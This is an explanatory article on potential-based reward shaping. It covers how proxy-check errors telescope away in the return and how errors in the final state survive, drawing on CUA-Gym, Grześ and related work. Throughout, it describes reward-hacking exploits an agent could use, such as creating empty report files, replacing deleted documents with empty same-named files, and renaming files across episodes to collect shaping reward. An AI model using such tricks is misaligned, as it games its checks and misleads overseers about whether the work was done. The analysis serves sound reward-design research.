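# Which errors in a proxy state check survive telescoping in potential-based reward shaping

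## Progress rewards, proxy checks and potentials

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings (the environment), receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more of them. Reward shaping adds further rewards to the ones that define the task, usually to make training faster. However, an agent may learn to collect the added rewards without doing the task. This risk is greatest when an automatic test triggers the extra reward and something other than real progress can satisfy the test. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of shaping that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This guarantee holds even if the extra rewards rest on a faulty test, but only under conditions that a practical training setup can easily break.

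### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper). A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the state includes the files on the disk and the contents of every open window. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a click or a typed line, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

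What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.91 to the return on the tenth step and about 0.37 on the hundredth. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. When chance plays a part, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

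Many tasks have only one natural reward, given at the end if the result is correct, as when an agent has to write an accurate report. This kind of reward is hard to game by accident, but agents learn slowly from it. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if the task needs many right actions in a row, nearly every early episode ends with a reward of zero, which doesn't show which failures came closest. Even a success is not very informative, because a single number at the end of a hundred steps doesn't show which dozen mattered.

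### Rewards for milestones

The obvious remedy is to reward progress. Designers pick milestones that a successful episode would normally pass and attach a small reward to each.

An example in Klassen's slides shows how badly this can go. A bicycle must move along a row of positions to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back gives -1, so moving forward and then back gives a net reward of +1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this pair for long enough collects more than the 100 at the goal. The same problem has occurred in practice. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. Their agent drove in circles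 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The bicycle's extra reward was at least based on a correct measurement, since the agent was moving towards the goal each time it received the reward. The same is true of another example in the slides, a grid world where the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order. The state in that experiment was enlarged to record which flags the agent already had, so the program could look up how many it had collected.

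When an agent does office work on a computer, no variable in the machine records whether it has reached a milestone such as "the agent has analysed the sales data". The designer has to use a stand-in that a short script can test, such as whether a file exists, a cell contains a formula, or a page contains a certain word. This test is called a proxy check, and the designer hopes it passes exactly when the agent has reached the milestone. A false positive occurs when the check passes but the agent has not reached the milestone.

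*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a proxy check. The system it describes generates training tasks for computer-use agents, 32,112 of them in the published dataset, and uses a language-model agent to write a scoring script for each task. The scripts award partial credit towards a score between 0 and 1. In early prototypes, the script-writing agent could see the code that constructed the finished solution, and some of its scripts were shortcuts. One added 0.3 to the score if a file named report.xlsx existed in the user's home directory, without checking the file's contents. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this check by creating an empty file at the right path.

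The system now rejects such a script before it enters the dataset. A static scan, which inspects the script's text without running it, looks for a list of forbidden patterns, including credit for the bare existence of a file. The scan catches errors that the system's other acceptance tests cannot. Two of those tests require the script to give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to the finished solution. A script with the existence check can pass both, because the report is absent at the start and present, with everything else, at the end. Neither test covers the state in between, where the file exists but is empty.

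The scan does not remove the problem altogether, either. One of the patterns that Wang and colleagues print as typical of the dataset is a script for a filing task, in which the agent must move six documents from the desktop into the right folders. The script gives one sixth of the score for each file name that is present in its proper folder and absent from the desktop. The printed code never opens a document, so an agent that deleted all six originals and created empty files with the same names in the right folders would get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the safeguards reduce the number of "state proxies that correlate with task success" without formally eliminating them.

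Wang and colleagues cite the earlier ZeroGUI project, which used a vision-language model to judge the agent's work. Its ablation experiments (comparisons with parts of the method removed) confirmed that false-positive rewards destabilise training. CUA-Gym computes its score once, from the state in which the episode ends, so the rejected file check was never a step-by-step progress reward. But it is the sort of check a designer would use in one.

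### Potential-based shaping

Suppose the designer keeps the check but changes what the agent receives for passing it. Instead of attaching rewards to events, the designer attaches a number to every state, Φ(s), which is meant to say how far the task has progressed in that state. Φ is the potential. On a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus a shaping reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

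Ignoring γ, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3, so riding back and forth no longer produces a net gain.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues compares two decision processes that differ only in that one has the task reward alone and the other has the task reward plus F. If F has the potential form, the two processes have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the converse in full. If F cannot be written in the potential form for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and task reward, no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. A bonus of another form may therefore be harmless in a particular task,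 but guaranteeing this requires knowing more about that task.

Ng and colleagues allow Φ to be any function of the state, so it doesn't have to be accurate. A good potential speeds up learning and a poor one may slow it down, but neither changes the optimal policy. This matters for proxy checks because a potential built on a check that sometimes passes wrongly will score certain states too high, but it is still a function of the state, so the theorem still applies.

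Later papers state the assumptions of the 1999 result in different ways. The result covers two cases. In the first, γ is below 1 and the process may go on forever (an infinite horizon). In the second, γ equals 1 and the process has an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it collects no further reward. Klassen adds that every policy must reach this state with probability 1. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) stresses that the proof extends only to these cases, and refers to a single absorbing state. Having a single state is important because if all episodes finish there, the final potential is the same whatever the agent did on the way.

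*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) also requires the potential to be bounded, which always holds in a process with finitely many states. For tasks that can end in several different states, a common convention adds a more substantial requirement, that every terminal state have zero potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that this convention came later than the 1999 theorem and is not part of it.

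An episode that stops after a fixed number of steps fits neither of the original cases. The state at the cut-off depends on the policy, so, as *On the Sample Efficiency* notes, maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return. Most training of computer-use agents has a step limit, which is 100 in CUA-Gym.

### The group-normalised advantage

The theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not how a training algorithm reaches them. A common choice of algorithm for language-model agents is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. If attempt i earns a total reward rᵢ, and the rewards in the group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of attempt i is Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts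 with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Adding the same amount to all four rewards leaves these advantages unchanged. If all attempts earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group, so learning is slow when rewards come only at the end and successes are rare. With groups of 16, the size that Wang and colleagues use, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has at least one success in less than 2 per cent of groups. Wang and colleagues give the advantage formula for GSPO, a related algorithm, but in their runs they subtracted the mean without dividing by σ, arguing that the division amplifies noise when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

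### A sales report in ten steps

In an invented example, an agent has 10 steps to produce a correct sales report. At the end of step 10, a thorough inspection of the file's contents, assumed to be error-free, gives a task reward of 1 if the report is correct and 0 otherwise. Because the agent learns slowly from this reward alone, the designer adds potential-based shaping. The potential Φ comes from a proxy check of the kind that CUA-Gym rejects. Φ is 0.5 in any state where a report file exists, regardless of its contents, and 0 otherwise. No report file exists at the start.

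Four runs cover the cases of interest. All of them last the full 10 steps.

| Run | What the agent does | Potential after each step | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Works on the data, saves a correct report at step 6 and keeps it | 0 up to step 5, 0.5 from step 6 to step 10 | 1 |
| Fake-and-undo | Creates an empty report file at step 3 and deletes it at step 5 | 0.5 after steps 3 and 4, otherwise 0 | 0 |
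| Fake-and-leave | Creates an empty report file at step 3 and keeps it | 0 up to step 2, 0.5 from step 3 to step 10 | 0 |
| Idle | Never creates a file | 0 throughout | 0 |

The potential is correct at every step of the honest and idle runs. In the other two runs, it is wrong for as long as the empty file exists. The fake-and-undo run contains a transient error, a false reading that appears during the episode and is gone before the end. The fake-and-leave run contains a persistent error, a false reading that remains in the final state, where the check gives the empty file the same 0.5 as the honest agent's finished report.

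## How the sum cancels errors made along the way

In the fake-and-undo run, the potential rises by 0.5 when the empty file appears and falls by 0.5 when the agent deletes it. These changes cancel exactly, with or without discounting. A short calculation shows why, and also shows which errors do not cancel.

### The telescoping sum

Suppose an episode has T steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. On step t, the agent moves from state s_(t−1) to state s_t and receives the task reward plus the shaping reward γΦ(s_t) − Φ(s_(t−1)). The return multiplies everything on step t by γ^(t−1), so the shaping rewards enter it like this:

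| Step | Shaping reward | Weight | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ² | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
| … | … | … | … |
| T | γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1)) | γ^(T−1) | γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) |

In the last column, the term γΦ(s₁) from step 1 cancels the term −γΦ(s₁) from step 2, the term γ²Φ(s₂) from step 2 cancels its negative from step 3, and so on. Two terms have no partner: −Φ(s₀), because no step comes before the first, and γ^T Φ(s_T), because no step comes after the last. If G is the discounted sum of the task rewards, the shaped return is therefore

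G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γ inside the shaping reward makes the terms match. A state's potential enters the sum once when the agent arrives and again one step later, when it leaves. Without that γ, the two entries would have different weights and would not cancel.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that this identity holds for every individual trajectory, however the agent chose its actions. The 1999 theorem is about policies that can see the whole state, but the agents in their experiments see only a small window around themselves. Similarly, a computer-use agent sees the screen but not the whole disk. The sum still telescopes as long as the training program can compute Φ from the full state.

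### Which errors remain

Let Φ*(s) be the potential that the designer would have assigned if the proxy check passed exactly when the agent had reached the milestone, and let e(s) be the error, so that

Φ(s) = Φ*(s) + e(s)

In the sales example, e is 0.5 in every state with an empty report file and 0 everywhere else. Errors can also be negative. If the agent saves a correct report under a name the script does not look for, the check fails when it should pass, and e is −0.5.

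Because the shaping reward is a difference of potentials, it splits into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [γΦ*(s′) − Φ*(s)] + [γe(s′) − e(s)]

The second bracket has the same form as the first, with e in place of the potential, so it telescopes in the same way. Over the episode, the errors add

γ^T e(s_T) − e(s₀)

to the return. The errors at s₁, s₂ and every other state before the last have dropped out. It makes no difference how large they were, how many there were or how long they lasted. A false reading of 1,000 that persists for fifty steps cancels as completely as a false reading of 0.5 that persists for two. The only proviso is that the training program must use the same reading of a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it, which a check that changes during training may violate.

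The table below applies this to the fake-and-undo run.

| Step | Potential before and after | Shaping reward, γ = 1 | Shaping reward, γ = 0.99 | Weight, γ = 0.99 | Contribution, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 (creates file) | 0, 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.495 | 0.9801 | +0.485149500 |
| 4 (keeps file) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.970299 | −0.004851495 |
| 5 (deletes file) | 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.96059601 | −0.480298005 |
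| 6 to 10 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.951 down to 0.914 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | | 0 |

With γ = 1, the run gains 0.5 and loses 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent deletes the file two steps after creating it, so discounting shrinks the loss slightly more than the gain. An agent also loses (1 − γ)Φ on each step it stays at a positive potential. Here it loses 0.005 at step 4, which exactly offsets the benefit of postponing the larger loss. The cancellation is exact only for the discounted sum. The plain sum of the γ = 0.99 rewards is −0.01, which matters if the training algorithm adds rewards without discounting them.

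### Loops and single steps

The run's total reward is zero, but step 3 alone gives a reward of 0.495. An agent that kept creating and deleting the file throughout the episode would receive a positive reward for each creation and a negative one for each deletion.

More generally, suppose the agent leaves a state s and returns to it L steps later. The shaping reward over the loop, discounted from its start, sums to (γ^L − 1)Φ(s). This is zero if γ = 1 or if Φ(s) = 0, as in the fake-and-undo run. Otherwise, it is slightly negative if Φ(s) is positive and slightly positive if Φ(s) is negative, as it is when the designer uses minus the distance to a goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar put this gain at no more than about 0.06 for a loop of six actions in their experiments, where γ = 0.99.

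That profit still gives the agent no reason to loop instead of finishing the task. Repeated forever, the loop earns a total of −Φ(s). An agent that goes straight from s to a terminal state with zero potential earns the same total in shaping reward, but sooner, and also gets the task's own reward.

The errors cancel only if the agent also loses reward when the potential falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), so their agent gained when the potential rose and lost nothing when it fell. Under such a bonus, the sales agent would receive 0.5 every time it created an empty file. In their grid-navigation tasks, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells yielded about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task. In evaluation, where each agent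 always took its most probable action, nearly every episode contained a loop.

### Errors in the starting state

The term −e(s₀) survives telescoping, but it usually doesn't affect which policy is best, because the starting state is set before the agent does anything. If the computer already contains an empty report file when the episode begins, e(s₀) is 0.5, and every run starts with a deduction of 0.5, whether the agent then works honestly, cheats or does nothing. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for ignoring the first potential: it is identical for all trajectories from one starting state.

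If the starting state is random, the average deduction is −E[e(s₀)], where E is the expected value. This is still the same for every policy, provided the policy doesn't affect the choice of starting state. In GRPO, the constant already disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward.

The argument fails if the environment is not reset between episodes, because the last state of one episode then becomes the first state of the next, and the agent can influence it. For example, if one attempt leaves an empty report file behind and the next attempt runs on the same machine, the second attempt begins with a deduction of 0.5 that the first one caused. If both belong to the same GRPO group, comparing them is no longer fair.

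An agent could also exploit this over a series of episodes. If it has a correct report on the disk, it could rename the file just before the episode ends, so that the check no longer finds it. The next episode would then start with a potential of 0 instead of 0.5, and the agent could collect 0.5 by changing the name back. Whether it gains overall depends on how the earlier episode's final potential is treated. If that potential counts in full and γ = 1, the agent loses 0.5 by renaming the file and regains it in the next episode. If the training program sets every terminal potential to zero, the renaming does not reduce the earlier episode's return, and the agent comes out 0.5 ahead. An algorithm that credits each episode's return only to the actions in that episode would not reinforce the renaming directly, but one that carries value estimates from one episode to the next could.

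### Net exploitable return

What matters for training is whether false readings can make one policy look better than another. For two policies π₁ and π₂, the net exploitable return is the difference between what the errors add to each:

E₁[γ^T e(s_T) − e(s₀)] − E₂[γ^T e(s_T) − e(s₀)]

Here E₁ and E₂ are the expected values when the agent follows π₁ and π₂. If both policies have the same starting states, the e(s₀) terms cancel, and the difference depends only on errors in the final state. The net exploitable return between the fake-and-undo run and the idle run is 0. Both runs also have a task reward of 0, so the agent gains nothing by creating the file and deleting it again.

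The split into Φ* and e helps locate errors, but the policy-invariance argument doesn't need it. For any Φ, the difference between two policies' shaped returns is the difference between their task returns plus the difference between their expected final terms, γ^T Φ(s_T). If the expected final terms are equal for all policies, shaping leaves every gap between policies unchanged, and therefore their whole ranking. The argument doesn't assume that a high potential means progress, which is why the 1999 theorem can allow any function of the state.

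In the infinite-horizon case of the 1999 theorem, the final term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks towards zero as T grows. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) rely on this case in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They propose using a language model's estimate of progress as the potential, and conclude that the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong in individual states without changing the set of optimal policies.

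They also checked the claim on a small example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Moving forward twice earns a reward of 1, while the other action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the start. Without shaping, the best policy has a value of 0.9. They tried a potential of 0 everywhere, a potential of 1 everywhere, a potential with its sign flipped, and an adversarial one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. The best policy was the same each time, although its shaped value ranged from −5.05 to 1.4. For the potential of 1 everywhere, the formula gives 0.9 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71, which matches their result. The 0.81 comes from the final state, whose potential they did not set to zero. A sufficiently negative potential there would have made it better never to finish, so the example checks only the four potentials they tried.

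### A wrong potential as a wrong first guess

Even if an error cancels from the return, it may have affected which actions the agent tried on the way. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a research note first published in 2003, describes this effect exactly for algorithms that learn Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

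Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Wiewiora compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some initial table Q₀. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts from Q₀ + Φ, with the potential of each state added to all the Q-values in that state. On the first update, the term in square brackets for the shaped learner is

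r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

For the unshaped learner it is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to every later update, so the tables always differ by exactly Φ.

The two learners also behave in the same way if they choose actions using only the differences between the Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every action's Q-value doesn't change those differences. The common methods choose this way, such as taking the action with the highest value, or doing so most of the time and otherwise acting at random. The proof is for Q-learning, but Wiewiora extends the result to related methods that also learn from the difference between successive estimates.

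A false reading of 0.5 is equivalent to an initial estimate that is 0.5 too high, which the agent has to correct through experience. Suppose all the Q-values in the sales example would otherwise start at 0, the agent has not yet earned any task reward, and α = 0.1. In the unshaped learner's table, every action starts at 0.5 in any state with an empty report file. Deleting the file leads to a state valued at 0, so the estimate for deletion drops from 0.5 to 0.45 on the first attempt. It falls below 0.05 after 22 attempts if the value of the next state stays at 0. The estimate for an action that keeps the empty file falls more slowly, because the action leads to another state whose value is also 0.5 too high. The bracketed term in the update is then only 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, and the estimate falls by 0.0005 on the first attempt.

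While this lasts, the agent will tend to create the empty file and then avoid deleting it. The check also doesn't help with the next stage. The agent already received the milestone's reward when it created the empty file, so if it then fills the file with a correct report, the potential stays at 0.5 and the shaping reward is −0.005.

The direction of the error may matter too. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial Q-values are below their optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, starting with values that are too high reduces this to polynomial time. An agent that visits an overrated state lowers its estimate and moves on, but it may never visit an underrated state often enough to correct the estimate. A check that wrongly fails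 could therefore slow learning more than one that wrongly passes, even though both errors cancel from the return.

Language-model agents trained with GRPO don't usually have Q-values. If the algorithm scores each attempt only by its total reward, a cancelled error does no harm because it doesn't change the total. But correct intermediate readings cancel too, so they don't speed up learning. Both the harms and the benefits of shaping depend on the algorithm using individual rewards from during the episode.

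### Experiments with imperfect potentials

The simplest mistaken potential is wrong by the same amount in every non-terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested such constant shifts on an agent crossing a grid, with a potential based on the exact number of moves to the goal. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, just one shift for each starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. That shift exactly offset the initial Q-values, as Wiewiora's result would suggest. With the other shifts, performance did not improve in that time, even though the potential still ranked all the states correctly.

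They also tested two standard control problems with potentials that captured only part of the task. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the potential measured how upright the pole was but ignored the limits of the track. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a car back and forth to get out of a valley. The potential was the car's speed, which is misleading whenever the car has to slow down and turn round. With a suitable shift, agents in both problems learned faster or more reliably than agents without shaping. The right shift depended on the task reward. Lowering every non-terminal potential by 100 gave the best results in Mountain Car, where each step costs 1. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1, all the downward shifts they tried left performance close to zero.

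Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a misleading potential with an accurate one. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The misleading potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles and may lead the agent to a dead end. The accurate one used the length of the shortest open path. Both equalled −1 at the start. They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns from the rewards on individual steps and a value estimate. They registered the main comparisons in advance and ran each condition ten times. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so a higher score means faster learning.

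| Obstacle and agent's view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 cells | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 cells | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 cells | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 cells | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit in any of the four settings, and it slowed learning at the wall when the agent had the smaller view (p = 0.002). It also caused many more early deaths. With the larger view, 53 per cent of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, against 22.5 per cent without shaping. This happened partly because terminal states are assigned zero potential. Halfway along the path, a step into lava raised the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, death and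 success produce the same discounted shaping reward, so lava is never the optimal choice, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet.

The table also shows that shaping with an accurate potential does not always help. At the wall with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and went round in loops until time ran out, whereas all ten without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the small positive reward that an agent receives for standing still at a negative potential, so they shifted the potential upwards to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar lack of benefit in a trading game, with a potential taken directly from the game's known mathematical solution. Across five pairs of runs, shaping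 changed the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Slow learning with a proxy check therefore does not by itself show that the check is at fault.

Incomplete and incorrect plans are closer to faulty milestones. Müller and colleagues gave their agents a plan written with imperfect knowledge of the task and set the potential to the number of the highest plan step reached so far. In a household task, a robot had to collect keys, open doors and recharge itself before reaching a goal, and one version of the plan began with ten useless steps. In a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, the plan called for collecting four pieces of wood in a row, although the agent could carry only one. They ran each method ten times, for 500,000 steps per run.

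With a potential that rose by the same amount for each step of the plan, the agent never succeeded in the household task with the useless steps. In the crafting game, only one of the ten runs learned to finish the task, and not reliably. The problem was that shaping subtracts (1 − γ)Φ on every move, and this loss grows with the potential while the reward for the next milestone does not. By Müller and colleagues' formula with γ = 0.99, an agent that has just completed step 2 of the plan can look for step 3 for another 67 moves before it loses what it gained from step 2. After step 11, it has only 8 moves. They replaced the equal increments with a potential that grew by a factor of 32 at each step, which allows 343 moves at every stage. The agents then learned the household task despite the useless steps, and all ten solved the crafting game reliably after 150,000 steps. The plans were equally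 wrong in both cases, so the improvement came from the scale of the potential.

Plans written by language models have been less successful. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), off-the-shelf models planned simplified versions of the paper's tasks, but their plans consistently stopped short of the goal and were ineffective for shaping.

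*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) contains the most direct test of wrong readings. Müller and Kudenko showed a small vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. A neural network turned the answers into a potential between 0 and 0.9. The vision-language model's accuracy ranged from 47.7 per cent for opening a drawer to 75.3 per cent for opening a microwave. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5 per cent. On the four robot-arm tasks outside the kitchen setting, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time.

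Shaping with these potentials still sped up learning in all five tasks of the main comparison, with five runs per method. In the other two tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, it did slightly better than training without shaping. Müller and Kudenko also tested an earlier method that adds the learned score itself to the task reward, rather than the score's change from one state to the next. This method interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks and could settle on a worse policy, because its sum doesn't cancel the errors.

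Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave correct labels at a fixed rate. At each rate, they trained 20 agents to open a door. The agents learned faster than without shaping when at least 60 per cent of the labels were correct. They still learned the task when every label was wrong and the potential steered them away from the goal. It is unclear how much the wrong labels delayed them, because the paper's description is inconsistent. Müller and Kudenko report that agents with less than 50 per cent label accuracy tended to do worse than the unshaped agents early in training, but also that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped ones. These statements could both be true if the shaped agents fell behind at first and overtook the others later. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may have made exploration more efficient.

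Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet measured this effect for language-model scores. They switched off the shaping reward in their small training experiment because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks.

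## False readings that still hold when the episode ends

An agent can't change the starting potential, but it can strongly influence the other term that survives telescoping, γ^T Φ(s_T). Its actions determine the state in which the episode ends and often the number of steps T. A false reading in the final state therefore enters the return. Whether the agent benefits depends on how the training program treats the final state's potential.

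### Keeping or zeroing the last potential

In the fake-and-leave run of the sales example, the agent creates an empty report file at step 3 and never deletes it. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is +0.5 at step 3 and 0 on every other step, because the potential changes only at step 3. The agent therefore ends the run with a total shaping reward of 0.5 for creating an empty file.

Suppose the training program sets the terminal potential to zero, regardless of the proxy check's result. Step 10, the last step, then goes from a state with potential 0.5 to one with potential 0, so its shaping reward is −0.5. This cancels the earlier shaping reward, and the run earns 0. The table gives the returns of all four runs with γ = 1.

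| Run | Task reward | Return with terminal potential kept | Return with terminal potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fake-and-undo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake-and-leave | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest run also loses 0.5 because the program sets the potential to zero regardless of the file's contents. Some designers therefore keep the terminal potential to give credit for partial progress.

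Zeroing the terminal potential also removes the error caused by a false negative. If the agent saves a correct report under a name that the script doesn't look for, it earns 1 without zeroing, but would earn 1.5 under the expected name. With zeroing, it earns 1 under either name.

In GRPO, even a small leftover potential can have a large effect. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so if the terminal potential is kept, one fake-and-leave run among three idle runs gets the same advantage as one correct report among three failures. This would be true even if the potential for the empty file were only 0.01. When successes are rare, most groups contain none, so the fake would have the highest reward in nearly every group where it occurs. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, at least keeps the advantage proportional to the potential.

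### Two goals with different potentials

The rule that terminal states should have zero potential comes from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), which includes an example of what can happen without it. An agent in a state with potential 0 can choose between two goals, either of which ends the episode. Goal g₁ has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while goal g₂ has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose g₂ because its task reward is higher.

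| Choice | Return with potential kept | With γ = 0.99 | Return with potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 + 1,000γ | 990 | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 | 100 |

If the potentials are kept, g₁ wins whenever 1,000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.1). Designers rarely use a discount factor lower than that.

In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ had instead suggested giving no shaping reward on the step that enters the goal. He rejected this in the 2017 paper because the same difference in potential can arise one state earlier. Without the last shaping reward, the sum stops at step T − 1 and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)). The fake-and-leave run and a run that deleted the empty file on step 10 would both keep 0.5, so even a transient error would increase the return. A programmer can easily omit the last shaping reward by accident, for example by ending the training loop when the agent submits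 its work, before computing that reward.

The 1999 paper also had a condition for goal states, but it concerned the shaping reward for actions taken in the goal, where the agent no longer acts. A goal with a potential of 1,000 can still satisfy that condition. In his conference slides, Grześ compares the three versions of the condition and identifies Φ(goal) = 0 as the necessary one.

Grześ applies the rule to whatever state an episode stops in, even when a step limit cuts the episode off. The same state can have its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. With several agents, the leftover term can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In a two-step coordination game, Grześ turned the worst outcome, worth −10, into an equilibrium by giving it a large enough potential.

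### The exact condition

For policies with the same starting states, shaping preserves the differences between their expected returns exactly when the expected discounted terminal potential, E[γ^T Φ(s_T)], is the same for every policy. The simplest way to meet this condition is to set the terminal potential to zero, which makes the term 0 in every episode.

The best policy may remain the best even if the condition fails. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* accordingly presents a step-by-step version of the condition as sufficient for preserving the optimal policies, not as necessary. In the sales example, with the terminal potential kept, the honest run earns 1.5 and the fake-and-leave run only 0.5. But this depends on how often honest work succeeds. If the best honest policy produces a correct report one time in five and otherwise runs out of time before saving a file,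 its expected return is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, while saving an empty file reliably earns 0.5. With the terminal potential set to zero, the honest policy earns 0.2 and the empty file earns 0.

Nonzero terminal potentials can also work. Grześ gives a second derivation for γ = 1, using a linear programme (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) whose unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. After the intermediate potentials cancel, shaping adds the potential of each goal multiplied by the probability of ending there. These probabilities sum to 1, so if all goals have the same potential C, shaping adds C under every policy. The derivation assumes that every policy eventually reaches a goal, and shaping would not add C under a policy that ran forever.

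With γ below 1, the same constant adds γ^T C, which is larger for shorter episodes if C is positive. Suppose the sales agent can submit at any step, every terminal state has a potential of 20, and γ = 0.99. An agent that submits an empty report on the first step receives 20 × 0.99 = 19.8. One that works for all ten steps and submits a correct report receives 20 × 0.904 from the potential and 0.914 from the task, for a total of about 19.0, which is less than it would receive by giving up immediately.

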